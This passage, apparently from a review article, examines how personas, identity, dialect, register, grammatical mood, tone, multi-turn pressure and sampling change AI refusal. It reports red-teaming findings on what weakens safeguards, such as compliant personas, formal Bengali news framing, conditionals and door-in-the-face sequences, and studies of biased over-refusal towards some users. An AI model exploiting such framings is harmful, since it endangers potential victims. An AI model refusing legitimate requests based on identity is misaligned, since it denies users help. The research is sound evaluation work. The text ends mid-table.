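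Two models that developers had trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 refused none of the attacks with any persona, including the safety monitor. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the loss of earlier safety training. They measured refusal only on attacks, so their results don't show whether the safety monitor persona would also make models refuse harmless requests more often.

### Personas attributed to the user

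*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) tested three models on factual questions, varying what each was told about the user's education, command of English and country. Claude refused to answer users with little education and non-native English almost 11 per cent of the time. Llama 3 refused them 1.83 per cent of the time and GPT-4 0.03 per cent. The questions came from ordinary tests of truthfulness and science, so the models had no good reason to refuse anyone.

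The 11 per cent figure is for low education and non-native English combined, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The models tested are more than two years old. In the study, the same description of the user led to frequent refusal in one model and almost none in another, so the effect depended strongly on the model. The study doesn't show whether a claim such as "I am a scriptwriter" helps a user to get harmful requests past a model. Users can also reveal who they are through dialect, which may affect a model differently from a stated identity.

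### Identities that the prompt only mentions

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models how a person with a given identity would classify a text. The study covered 15 identities based on gender, race, religion and disability, and three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. All three tasks are harmless, so every refusal was an error, and the results don't measure how well the models refuse harmful requests.

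The researchers also wrote nine paraphrases of each task, which differed in phrasing and in how strictly they required the model to answer with a label. For each of about 12,700 texts, the researchers used a Monte Carlo method, drawing ten of the 135 possible combinations of identity and paraphrase at random. Each identity and paraphrase appeared about equally often, so their averages are comparable.

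On average, the models refused 14.7 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, 5.6 per cent of the politeness prompts and 1.4 per cent of those about sentence logic. Refusal rates varied far more between models than between tasks. Llama 2 13B refused 87 per cent of the offensiveness prompts, while Qwen2.5 32B refused none. The two Llama 2 models, which date from 2023, produced about 70 per cent of all refusals in that task. Without them, the average falls from 14.7 to 5.1 per cent.

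Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to estimate how much each language model, task, identity and paraphrase raises or lowers the log odds of refusal. The choice of language model had the largest effects, with coefficients as low as −19.34 for Qwen2.5 32B compared with Llama 2 13B. The offensiveness task raised the log odds by 4.16 compared with sentence logic. Among the identities, "Black person" had a coefficient of 2.62 and "White person" 2.18, while "man" was close to zero. The paraphrases had smaller effects.

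Each of these coefficients compares one category with a reference category, so it is not a share of variance, which depends on the spread across all the categories. The largest coefficients are also partly artificial. Qwen2.5 32B never refused, so its log odds of refusal are minus infinity, and its coefficient of −19.34 mostly reflects the penalty that this kind of regression places on large coefficients.

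The regression also has no interaction terms. It assumes that "Black person" raises the log odds of refusal equally in every model, so it can't show whether a persona affects some models more than others. A second analysis in the paper ranked model first, then task, identity and paraphrase, by how far refusal shifts when that factor alone is known. It therefore leaves out interactions too.

The effect of adding an identity to the prompt seems to depend on both the model and the identity. Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2 9B refused almost none of the offensiveness prompts without an identity, but 17 and 13 per cent respectively with one. Qwen2.5 32B refused none in either case. "Black person" and "White person" led to the most refusals in several Llama models, while "non-binary person" did in Qwen1.5 32B.

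Paraphrasing the prompt also had a large effect on refusal in some models. When the prompt left the form of the answer open, Qwen1.5 32B refused 52 per cent of the offensiveness prompts and Gemma 2 9B refused 40 per cent. Given their overall averages, they must have refused almost nothing under the stricter paraphrases. This difference looks minor when averaged over 16 models, because several of them hardly ever refused.

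Some of these answers may not have been refusals. The researchers used a program that counted an answer as a refusal if it began with certain phrases, including "I cannot" and "No,". Several of the prompts begin "Would a ...", and a model could answer "No" to such a question without refusing to answer it.

One version of the paper's abstract includes the conclusion that persona effects "have been overestimated". The version in the workshop proceedings replaces this with the finding that some personas increase false refusal further in some models, which fits the results better.

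The newest of the 16 models in the study date from 2024, and the later Llama and Qwen models refused much less than the earlier ones. But *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on neutral sentences naming social groups and found that GPT-5.2 still refused 17.8 per cent of the English sentences about a "Black person". Gemini refused none for any group.

### Why each persona needs several wordings

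*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) gave models personas that included "a black person" and "an african-american person". Gemma 7B refused 28.73 per cent of the time with the first wording and 3.00 per cent with the second. Researchers who had used only one of these personas would have reported a strong or a weak effect of race on Gemma's refusals, depending on the wording.

Wordings are nested in personas, so a tester who writes only one description per persona can't separate a model's reaction to the persona from its reaction to the words. With n(w) descriptions of each persona, the interaction that the tester observes is

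observed σ²(model × persona) = σ²(model × persona) + σ²(model × wording) / n(w)

Using several descriptions shrinks the second term, and the differences between them allow the tester to estimate it.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) measured how large this problem can be in decisions about consumer complaints, rather than in refusals. Two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested the writer's age, education, social class and type of area, with instructions to keep all the facts. This produced two wordings of each persona for each complaint. A third model, Jev, then gave the probability of each possible remedy.

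Persona effects that appeared in both rewriters' versions accounted for only about 1.6 per cent of the variance among versions of the same complaint. Systematic differences between the two rewriters accounted for 47 per cent, and the order of the answer options and random noise together accounted for 12 per cent. Another 39 per cent came from particular combinations of complaint, persona and rewriter.

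If Priest had used only one rewriter, it could not have separated that 39 per cent from the effect of the persona, which would have looked about 25 times as large. Some of the 39 per cent may be a real reaction to personas that only one rewriter conveyed clearly, but the design can't show how much. In a simpler comparison, two rewriters' versions of a complaint differed almost as much when they had the same persona (0.091 on average) as when they had different ones (0.092), on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap).

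The 1.6 per cent figure should not be applied to refusal. A system prompt that describes a psychopath is much less subtle than a complaint written in the style of a college graduate, so its effect is more likely to survive rewording, but a tester needs to try at least two wordings to check this.

The number of wordings a tester needs also depends on the claim. To estimate a model's average refusal rate over many personas, the tester can write one description per persona, since the average evens out variation in both persona and wording. To claim that a model refuses Muslim users more often than Christian ones, the tester needs several descriptions of each.

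### Persona and refusal signals inside the model

Interpretability researchers have found that some patterns in the numbers a model computes while answering correspond to behaviour such as refusing or playing a role. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared the pattern for refusal with the pattern for a compliant persona in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The two patterns were nearly independent, so the compliant persona is not simply the opposite of refusal.

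The persona pattern strongly affected whether the models refused. The evidence suggests that the refusal signal still formed, but that the persona interfered at a later stage, where the signal would normally shape the answer. Removing the persona pattern at that stage returned Llama's refusal rate to about its usual 97 per cent, while removing a random pattern made no difference. If this is right, a model can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. More than half of Llama's outputs under the compliant persona were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, so a lower refusal rate did not always mean usable help.

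*The Assistant Axis* (2026) studied the default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train a chat model to be. Moving Llama 3.3 70B towards this persona made it refuse requests that it had answered harmfully in character. Zhong and Li found that the default assistant, the compliant persona and refusal have largely separate patterns, so a role may affect refusal in more than one way.

Li and colleagues suggest that steering a model towards a trait, by altering its internal activity directly, is dangerous when the trait's activity pattern points away from refusal. They regard this as a partial explanation that holds mainly for Llama. They also compared steering with prompting in the layers most relevant to safety. Two ways of prompting a persona produced internal activity with a similarity of 0.83 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction, but the similarity between prompting and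 steering was only 0.11 to 0.20. Persona prompts may therefore change refusal by a different route from steering, which is a reason for caution about all steering experiments.

### How large the model-by-persona component is

The effect of a persona on refusal clearly depends on the model. The persona "a good person" raises refusal in DeepSeek and lowers it in three other models, and the abortion survey led to refusals in only one model. These results don't show how large the interaction between model and persona is, because neither study reports a variance component for it.

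In a rough estimate from Li and colleagues' rates, the 19 per cent for interaction and noise is larger than the 14 per cent for general differences between models. A model's own reaction to a persona typically moves its rate of unsafe answers about 7 percentage points from what the general effects predict. A rate measured under one persona typically has a larger absolute error, differing from the model's average over all personas by about 15 points.

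Both figures apply to strong personalities, harmful requests and unsafe answers. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested demographic identities in harmless tasks, and several of the later models hardly refused at all, so any interaction in those models could only be small.

The estimate from Li and colleagues also includes the effect of wording, because each persona had only one description. The Machiavellianism and narcissism personas have the same Big Five profile but different descriptions. Narcissism led to 11.5 points more unsafe answers than Machiavellianism in Llama and 11.4 points fewer in Gemma. The two personas are different concepts, so the gap does not only reflect wording, but it shows that a trait profile alone does not determine how a model responds.

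To separate a model's reaction to a persona from its reaction to one description of that persona, researchers would have to give several models the same harmful requests under several descriptions of each persona. The nine paraphrases in the study of 15 identities don't separate the two, because they reword the task but not the name of the identity.

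## How register, dialect and language change refusal

People can ask for the same thing in very different styles without stating who they are. A register is the style of language used in a particular kind of situation, so one person may use several in a day. A dialect is the form of a language shared by a group of speakers, often from one region or community, such as African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Tone is the attitude a writer expresses, such as politeness or fear. These categories overlap. For example, a Singaporean who switches from standard English to Singlish when texting a friend changes both dialect and register.

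To measure the effect of register alone, a tester has to change the vocabulary, grammar and forms of address while keeping everything else the same, including the act the user asks about, the level of detail, the kind of text requested, and any stated purpose or identity. This is difficult because people choose a register to suit their purpose. For example, a plea to a friend is normally less formal than a brief for a newspaper article.

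### Formal and colloquial Bengali

Formal written Bengali differs markedly from the Bengali used in everyday conversation. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026) introduced BanglaSafe, a set of 879 harmful prompts in 17 categories based on Bangladeshi law and documented cases, including acid attacks, dowry violence and mobile payment fraud. A native speaker wrote 309 of the prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 generated the other 570, and native speakers checked them line by line. Eighteen models each answered every prompt once, giving 15,822 answers.

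Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the answers, labelling each one as a refusal, a discussion of law or policy only, partly harmful (naming tactics or sources) or fully harmful (giving details such as doses, prices or scripts). The main measure combines the last two labels, so it counts unsafe answers rather than refusals.

| Condition | Framing | Partly or fully harmful (%) | Fully harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
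| English, direct | Plain question | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| English, institutional | Researcher's enquiry | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Bengali, formal | News report | 63.3 | 13.5 |
| Bengali, colloquial | Plea for help | 45.8 | 7.7 |
| Bengali, institutional | Official's case file | 55.7 | 14.0 |

Across matched requests, the rate of unsafe answers was 17 percentage points higher for formal Bengali prompts than for colloquial ones, and 13 points higher than for direct English. Colloquial Bengali had a lower rate than direct English, so the results don't show that models are generally less safe in Bengali. If only fully harmful answers count, the gap between the two Bengali styles shrinks to about 6 points, and the rate for formal Bengali is about 5 points lower than for direct English.

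The distinction between the labels therefore matters, and people find it hard to make. Two native speakers independently labelled 300 answers. Their agreement on whether an answer was unsafe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.67 with one speaker and 0.56 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Across all four labels, the speakers' kappa with each other was only 0.29.

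A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the models almost identically, but two safety classifiers gave different estimates of the register gap. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged 74.4 per cent of the answers to formal prompts and 53.3 per cent of those to colloquial ones, a gap of 21 points. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22.4 and 20.1 per cent respectively, a gap of 2 points.

Islam and colleagues attribute the classifiers' disagreement to different thresholds. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama Guard's kappa with the main judge was only 0.01. If it had simply applied a higher threshold and flagged the worst of the answers the judge considered unsafe, kappa would have been about 0.27.

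The register gap ran in the same direction in 17 of the 18 models, but switching from direct English to formal Bengali had a far less consistent effect. The rate of unsafe answers fell in six models and rose by more than 70 points in two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 26B. The median change was a rise of 6 points, and those two models pull the average up to 13.

Differences between models account for about 76 per cent of the variance in BanglaSafe's published rates for all 18 models and five conditions, as estimated by the mean-square method. Differences between conditions account for 3 per cent, and noise and the interaction between model and condition account for the other 21 per cent. Chance variation in the choice of prompts could explain less than a twentieth of that last share. The G coefficient for one condition is 0.78, much higher than the 0.43 for the Big Five personas, mainly because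 BanglaSafe's models differ so much, with average rates from 4 to 90 per cent.

Despite the high G, the order of two models can reverse by a wide margin. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave unsafe answers to 14.5 per cent of direct English prompts, compared with 51.4 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. In formal Bengali, the rates were 87.9 per cent for Gemini and 42.5 per cent for Llama. A model's rate in a given condition typically differed by about 15 points from what the general effects predict, roughly twice the difference for the personas.

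### Separating style from stated purpose

Islam and colleagues say their comparison of formal and colloquial Bengali isolates the effect of register. But the formal prompts also have a news-report framing, and the colloquial ones ask for help as a friend or in a personal emergency. The paper's own explanation depends on the news framing. One author read 200 unsafe answers to formal prompts and found that 194 followed the format of a newspaper investigation, with features such as invented bylines and a list of sources. The models seem to have treated the request as a journalism task, which could be due to the formal Bengali, the news framing or both.

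The institutional Bengali prompts are formal like the news prompts, but they are framed as an official's case file, and their rate of unsafe answers was about 7 points lower. This suggests that framing matters, though the institutional prompts also contain more English words, which could explain some of the difference. Framing could also explain some of the 13-point language effect, since the direct English prompts have no news framing.

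*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with scientific misconduct, changing one feature of a request at a time. Changing the stated goal from misleading people to improving a document lowered refusal only from 44.2 to 41 per cent (95 per cent interval for the change, −9.6 to +5.8 points). Only 13 rewritten requests tested this change, so a moderate effect is still possible. The largest difference came from replacing a request to do something with a question about whether it was acceptable. A test of register should therefore also keep the task the same, rather than compare a request for an article with a request for advice.

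A crossed design would put each request in both styles under both framings:

| | News report | Plea for help |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | A: 63.3% unsafe | B: not tested |
| Colloquial | C: not tested | D: 45.8% unsafe |

The missing combinations are realistic. A reporter might text a colleague in slang about a story, and someone in trouble might write a formal letter to an advice service. With all four rates, the tester can calculate:

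style effect = ½[(A − C) + (B − D)]

framing effect = ½[(A − B) + (C − D)]

BanglaSafe compares only formal Bengali with news framing against colloquial Bengali without it. The 17-point difference could come entirely from style or entirely from framing, or framing could add 22 points while formal style removes 5. Testing all four combinations of style and framing would separate the two effects and show whether news framing has a larger effect in formal Bengali than in colloquial Bengali.

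The design should have at least two independent wordings of each version, for the same reason as with personas, and an English version of each to measure the effect of language. It also needs harmless requests, which BanglaSafe lacks, to test whether colloquial Bengali looks safer partly because models are more likely to refuse anything sensitive in that style. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the full design has 3,200 prompts per model.

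Testers who use a language model to write versions of a prompt have to check which prompts it refuses to rewrite. *Not Safe for All*, a 2026 study of image generators, used a language model to translate prompts into five English dialects and kept only the prompts that the model translated into all five. The model's refusals disproportionately removed prompts from the most graphic categories. In a study of refusal, the same filtering would remove many of the requests that matter most.

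Testing formal style and news framing together is enough to predict what happens when Bangladeshi journalists use a model, because journalists will use them together. But a developer trying to fix the problem needs to test them separately, because more safety training in formal Bengali may do little if the models are mainly reacting to the news framing.

### Grammar and tone

Grammar is easier to vary without changing the purpose of a request. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless commands in seven other forms, including conditionals and questions in different tenses. They sent each harmful prompt ten times to each of 16 models, and counted it as successful if any of the ten answers gave harmful help. Conditionals succeeded most often in every model, at rates 15 to 71 percentage points higher than commands.

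The effect is smaller with a single attempt. For Gemma 2 2B, the biggest increase over commands was 60 points with ten attempts but 24 points when the model gave one answer without random sampling.

Gemma 2 2B refused all 100 harmful commands but only 76 of the conditional versions. It also refused 25 of the harmless commands but only 8 of the harmless conditionals. Most of the difference came from a lower general tendency to refuse conditionals, and only a little from a change in how well the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

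Klerings and colleagues link the problem to training data, in which most user prompts are commands. When they trained a Llama model on safety examples phrased in varied forms rather than only as commands, the success rate of attacks phrased as conditionals fell from 85 to 8 per cent, but the rate for commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent.

A tester can study the effect of tone by adding an emotional sentence and leaving the request itself unchanged. *EmoRSS* (2026) does this with 512 harmful and harmless requests, using six kinds of emotional expression and eight templates for each kind.

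Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven styles, including polite, angry, fearful and flattering, and tested them on 16 models. They report increases in unsafe answers of up to 57 percentage points. On HarmBench, one of their three sources of requests, the average rate of unsafe answers was about 10 per cent for the original wording and 36 per cent for the more natural set of rewrites. But the rates for individual styles ranged from 2.3 to 13.8 per cent. The 36 per cent probably counts a request if any of its eleven rewrites got an unsafe answer. Eleven attempts will usually find more failures than one, even if no style is riskier than the original wording.

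On HarmBench, only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles had rates above the original average. The polite style was below it, at 7.8 per cent. Tone therefore seems to affect a single request less than the headline figure suggests, although an attacker who can try every style still benefits.

Panda and Rai also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the prompts neutrally before giving them to the models, and they treat the resulting drop in unsafe answers as evidence that style causes the failures. On JailbreakHub, another of the sources, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unsafe answers was 49.4 per cent with the original prompts and 7.0 per cent after neutral rewriting. A rate so far below that for the original prompts suggests that GPT-4.1 removed more than the added style, perhaps also some of the harmful content or the tricks in the original prompts.

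Studies such as *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) measure how tone affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they are not evidence about refusal.

Strongly emotional prompts may also be unrepresentative of how people write. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users as blunt in 81.5 per cent of 250,000 conversations, neutral in 11.6 per cent, polite in 5.6 per cent, rude in 0.9 per cent and deferential in 0.4 per cent. A tester estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use should give blunt requests most of the weight.

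### Dialect and stated identity

A user's dialect can suggest an identity that the user never states. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared the two using about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B for a one-sentence response to each. In some conditions the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man, and in others the instruction was in AAVE, Singlish or standard English with no stated identity. Qwen never refused, so these results are for Gemma:

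| User's identity or dialect | Counted as refused (%) | Explicit refusals (out of 2,201) |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 28.9 | 7 |
| States that he is White | 20.7 | 15 |
| States that he is Singaporean | 18.8 | 6 |
| Standard English, no identity | 4.5 | 5 |
| AAVE, no identity | 5.4 | 3 |
| Singlish, no identity | 0.8 | 2 |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimate that a stated Black identity raised refusal by 7.5 points compared with a stated White one. When prompts used dialect instead of a stated identity, the gap between AAVE and standard English was only 0.6 points. They call this a "dialect jailbreak", but Gemma's rate was slightly higher for AAVE than for standard English with no identity. The large fall in refusal therefore came from leaving out the identity, and only Singlish reduced the rate further. No condition combined a stated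 identity with a dialect, so the study can't show whether writing in AAVE would reduce refusal for a user who also says he is Black.

Of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals, only 38 explicitly declined, and the user who said he was White received the most of these. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. Haq and Saldías include evasions because either way the user doesn't get the completed sentence. They also argue that a real need for clarification would not depend on the user's race, since the sentence openings were the same. The results are good evidence that stated identity changed the service users received, but weaker evidence that it triggered safety training.

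*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) found a strong association between dialect and refusal. Researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the models refused 44 per cent of requests on average. Explicit language and African American English in the transcripts, especially one racial slur, almost guaranteed refusal. The interviews also described graphic violence, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of dialect. The dialect was also in the transcripts, and it may affect a model differently when it is in the user's instructions.

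### Unequal safeguards

Differences like these can harm people in two ways. Over-refusal denies users help with legitimate work, such as analysing survivors' accounts for research. Haq and Saldías point out that some chat products store personal details and add them to later conversations, so a user who mentions an identity once could keep getting worse service without knowing why. When a model complies more readily with harmful requests in one language or register, the main risk is to potential victims, such as the people a Bengali-language payment scam would target.

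Refusal rates can differ greatly between languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three models on 572 harmful prompts translated into 14 languages. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9 per cent of the prompts and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9 per cent. These are small, older models, but their refusal rates in English would have been a poor guide to their behaviour in Yoruba.

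Safety data may omit the words some users have for local harms. Islam and colleagues searched 80,587 prompts in twelve English safety collections for 20 terms associated with harms in Bangladesh, such as "yaba", a methamphetamine drug, and found one match, "dowry". The missing terms may help explain why models miss some harmful requests in Bengali, but they can't explain the gap between formal and colloquial Bengali, because both use the same terms.

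To check whether a model protects different groups equally, a developer has to compare harmful compliance and over-refusal in each language and dialect. Even then, *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that limited language ability can make a model's refusals look better than they are. A model that barely understands Yoruba may give little harmful help because it gives little help of any kind, and its apparent safety could disappear as its Yoruba improves.

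## How wording, conversation history and repeated runs change refusal

Even with the same persona and register, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The user may have phrased it differently or asked later in a conversation, or the model may have given a different answer by chance. A given wording or history tends to affect a model in the same way each time, while random variation doesn't. The table lists these sources of variation from the most systematic to the most random:

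| Source | Where it appears in the variance |
|---|---|
| Wording | σ²(i) and σ²(pi) if each item has its own wording; σ²(c), σ²(pc) and σ²(ic) if one style runs through the whole test |
| Conversation history | σ²(c), σ²(pc) and σ²(ic) |
| Server batch | Usually the noise in σ²(pic,e), because users can't see or choose it |
| Random choice of words | The noise in σ²(pic,e) |

Wording and history can also add to the three-way interaction, when one model reacts to one item in one particular form.

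### Wording

Most refusal tests word each request only one way, so testers can't separate the effect of a request from the effect of its wording. Incidental differences in wording then count as differences between requests, and they tend to average out as testers add more requests. The effect of a phrasing used throughout the test doesn't average out, so a test made up only of commands can't show how the model responds to requests phrased as conditionals, however many commands it includes.

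Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, tested three versions of each of 300 requests, which ranged from clearly safe to clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 refused some versions and answered others for 75 of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 did so for 32 to 38, and Llama 3.1 405B for 18.

These counts include some random variation, because the design has only one answer per version. If a model refuses a request 90 per cent of the time whatever the wording, three answers will still be mixed 27 per cent of the time. Three answers can also only give a refusal rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so the design could hardly have found a request with a rate between 40 and 60 per cent. This weakens Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely truly undecided, which is based on finding almost no requests in that range.

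An overall refusal rate can't show how much wording matters. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 harmless requests that look risky. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B both refused about 4.7 per cent of the prompts, or about 500. A model could reach that total by refusing every version of about 100 requests, which would mean it was reacting to their content, or by refusing one version each of 500 requests, which would mean it was reacting to their wording.

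Anonto and colleagues report that the two models differ greatly in consistency, with a "confusion rate" of 40.9 per cent for Mistral and 0.4 per cent for Qwen. This rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75 on a measure of how differently the model processes a refused prompt and the most similar prompts it answered. It doesn't count requests that got mixed answers. Mistral's average score was 0.737, just below the threshold, and Qwen's was 0.670, so a modest difference in scores produces a very large difference in rates.

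Some studies show that the effect of wording depends on the model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) placed statements of legal authority before 200 requests on sexual subjects that might come up in criminal cases. Rewording the statement about a supreme court raised refusals from 29 to 55 in Apertus, lowered them from 43 to 34 in Gemma and changed them by only one in Llama. Every version still led to far more refusals than the requests alone, but the size of the increase in Apertus depended on the wording.

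The effect of wording also depends on the subject. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) includes harmless requests for recommendations, worded in several ways. Requests worded around advice or trust led to refusal 64 to 84 per cent of the time for doctors and nursing homes, but never for restaurants. Requests for a list never led to refusal for any service. Similarly, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed refusal a great deal when models rated offensiveness, less when they rated politeness and hardly at all in the task about sentence logic.

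Testers can easily change the meaning of a prompt when they intend to change only the wording. For example, asking for a list of doctors may not be the same request as asking for advice on which doctor to trust. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) compares five versions of several kinds of message in which a user disputes a model's answer. The judge counted models as abandoning their answer 0.9 per cent of the time with one version, and 25 to 30 per cent of the time with three others that left out an explicit request to reconsider. When told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it had no friends, and the judge counted this as abandoning the answer. Such replies made up between half and nearly all of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model.

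The kind of output requested can matter even more. Jordan (2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*) took 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused. Another version of each asked only for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of these in all four attempts. A tester who treated the two versions as paraphrases would greatly overestimate the effect of wording.

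### Conversation history

A test without conversation history measures refusal only at the first message. *Persistent Personas?* examined how refusal changes as a conversation continues. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews with the character, and others were about ordinary tasks such as recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from no history to the full length, and added the same test requests at each point.

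At the start of the conversations, models with a persona refused fewer unsafe requests and more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As the conversations went on, they refused more of the unsafe requests, approaching the rate for models without a persona. Refusals of harmless requests increased only in the interviews. In one interview, Gemma 3 27B at first answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show but refused it after 102 rounds.

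Testing only the first message would therefore overstate how much these personas weaken refusal over a long conversation, and would miss the increase in over-refusal during interviews. However, some of the requests labelled unsafe were mild, such as "What kind of drug is crack?", where the test counts refusal as correct even though any encyclopedia has the answer. The researchers also generated only two versions of each conversation, with the user's messages in different orders, so the study is better evidence about the effect of conversation length than about the effect of particular content.

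The user's messages in these conversations were all harmless. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found the opposite trend when a user keeps pressing for something harmful. Models became more likely to comply over conversations of up to 101 turns, although the growing history may not be the only cause.

Even one earlier exchange can have a large effect on whether a model refuses. People are sometimes more willing to grant a request after refusing a larger one, which psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique. Jordan tested whether it works on nine models, using 60 small requests for one negative opinion each, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. The large version of that request was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed.

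Each model received every small request ten times in each of four conditions: alone, after a harmless question on the same topic, after the large version, and after a large request on another topic. The models refused the large requests in most cases. Two judge models from other companies labelled each answer, which counted as compliance only if both agreed. These are the percentages for three of the conditions:

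| Model | Small request alone | After a harmless question | After the large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
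| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 |

The technique more than doubled compliance in Opus 5 and almost eliminated it in Gemini 3.1 Pro, though both models complied at similar rates when given the small request alone. Because the effects go in opposite directions, the interaction between model and technique would remain on the log-odds scale. The harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points.

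By the mean-square method, the models account for about 38 per cent of the variance in this table, the conditions for 29 per cent, and noise and the interaction between model and condition for the other 33 per cent. Judging by Jordan's confidence intervals, noise makes up less than a tenth of that 33 per cent. The G coefficient for one condition is 0.54, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.85. A compliance rate measured with one of these histories would typically differ by about 16 points from the model's average over many such histories.

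All nine models complied more often after the related large request than after the unrelated one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, so following a large request with a smaller version of it seems to raise compliance in every model. Refusing an unrelated request first raised compliance by 16.8 points in Opus 5 and 10.7 in Opus 4.5, but significantly lowered it in five other models. The change of subject could account for part of these effects, because the experiment has no condition with a harmless question on an unrelated topic.

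These results don't show that the technique gets models to give harmful help. The small requests ask for opinions about institutions, and refusing them is arguably over-refusal. Jordan also tried the technique on public benchmark requests that six models sometimes refused. No model became significantly more likely to comply, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, looked for effects of conversation history in a single 86-turn session with one model. The model readily analysed other companies but repeatedly said it couldn't evaluate its own provider or that provider's policies. Lee describes this as refusal that depends on the state of the conversation, including the pressure that has built up in it. But the refused questions were also about a different subject, and Lee didn't ask them again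 in a new conversation, so the model might have refused them at the first turn as well. Lee makes no claim about causes or about other models, and the session is best treated as a source of ideas for controlled tests.

### Server batches

A model can give different answers to an identical prompt even at a temperature of zero. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding produces slightly different totals. This rarely matters, but when two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that word affects the rest of the answer.

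Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how often changing the batch changes a refusal. In tests of three small models at a temperature of zero, it changed 0.51 per cent of safety labels and 0.14 per cent of capability labels, which record whether the model answered ordinary test questions correctly. The difference seemed to show that refusals are unusually fragile.

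Further checks greatly weakened that conclusion. Kadadekar read 63 cases in which the label had changed and found that the model's behaviour had changed in only 17. The rest were errors in the automatic scoring, for example when a model had refused both times but in different words. The corrected rate, which depends on one person's reading, is about 0.16 per cent, close to the original rate for capability labels.

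A larger test of 15 models found that safety and capability labels changed about equally often. Depending on the model, the rate for safety labels ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent. About twice as many answers changed from compliance to refusal (159) as from refusal to compliance (81). A separate test varied which other requests were in the batch. In that test, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers, but it could detect only an overall effect of at least 4.7 points.

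Kadadekar also reran 55 of the cases from the first test. With standard software, 22 labels changed again, but none did with software that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch. An operator who controls the software can therefore remove batch effects, so they aren't strictly random. A user or outside tester doesn't know what else is in the batch, so for them the effect is part of the noise. It seems to be a small part, at least in the small models Kadadekar tested.

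### Random choice of words

At temperatures above zero, a model chooses words partly at random. A number called a seed determines those choices, so a new seed can produce a different answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

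Over all 20 runs, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The share was lower among the five runs at each temperature:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
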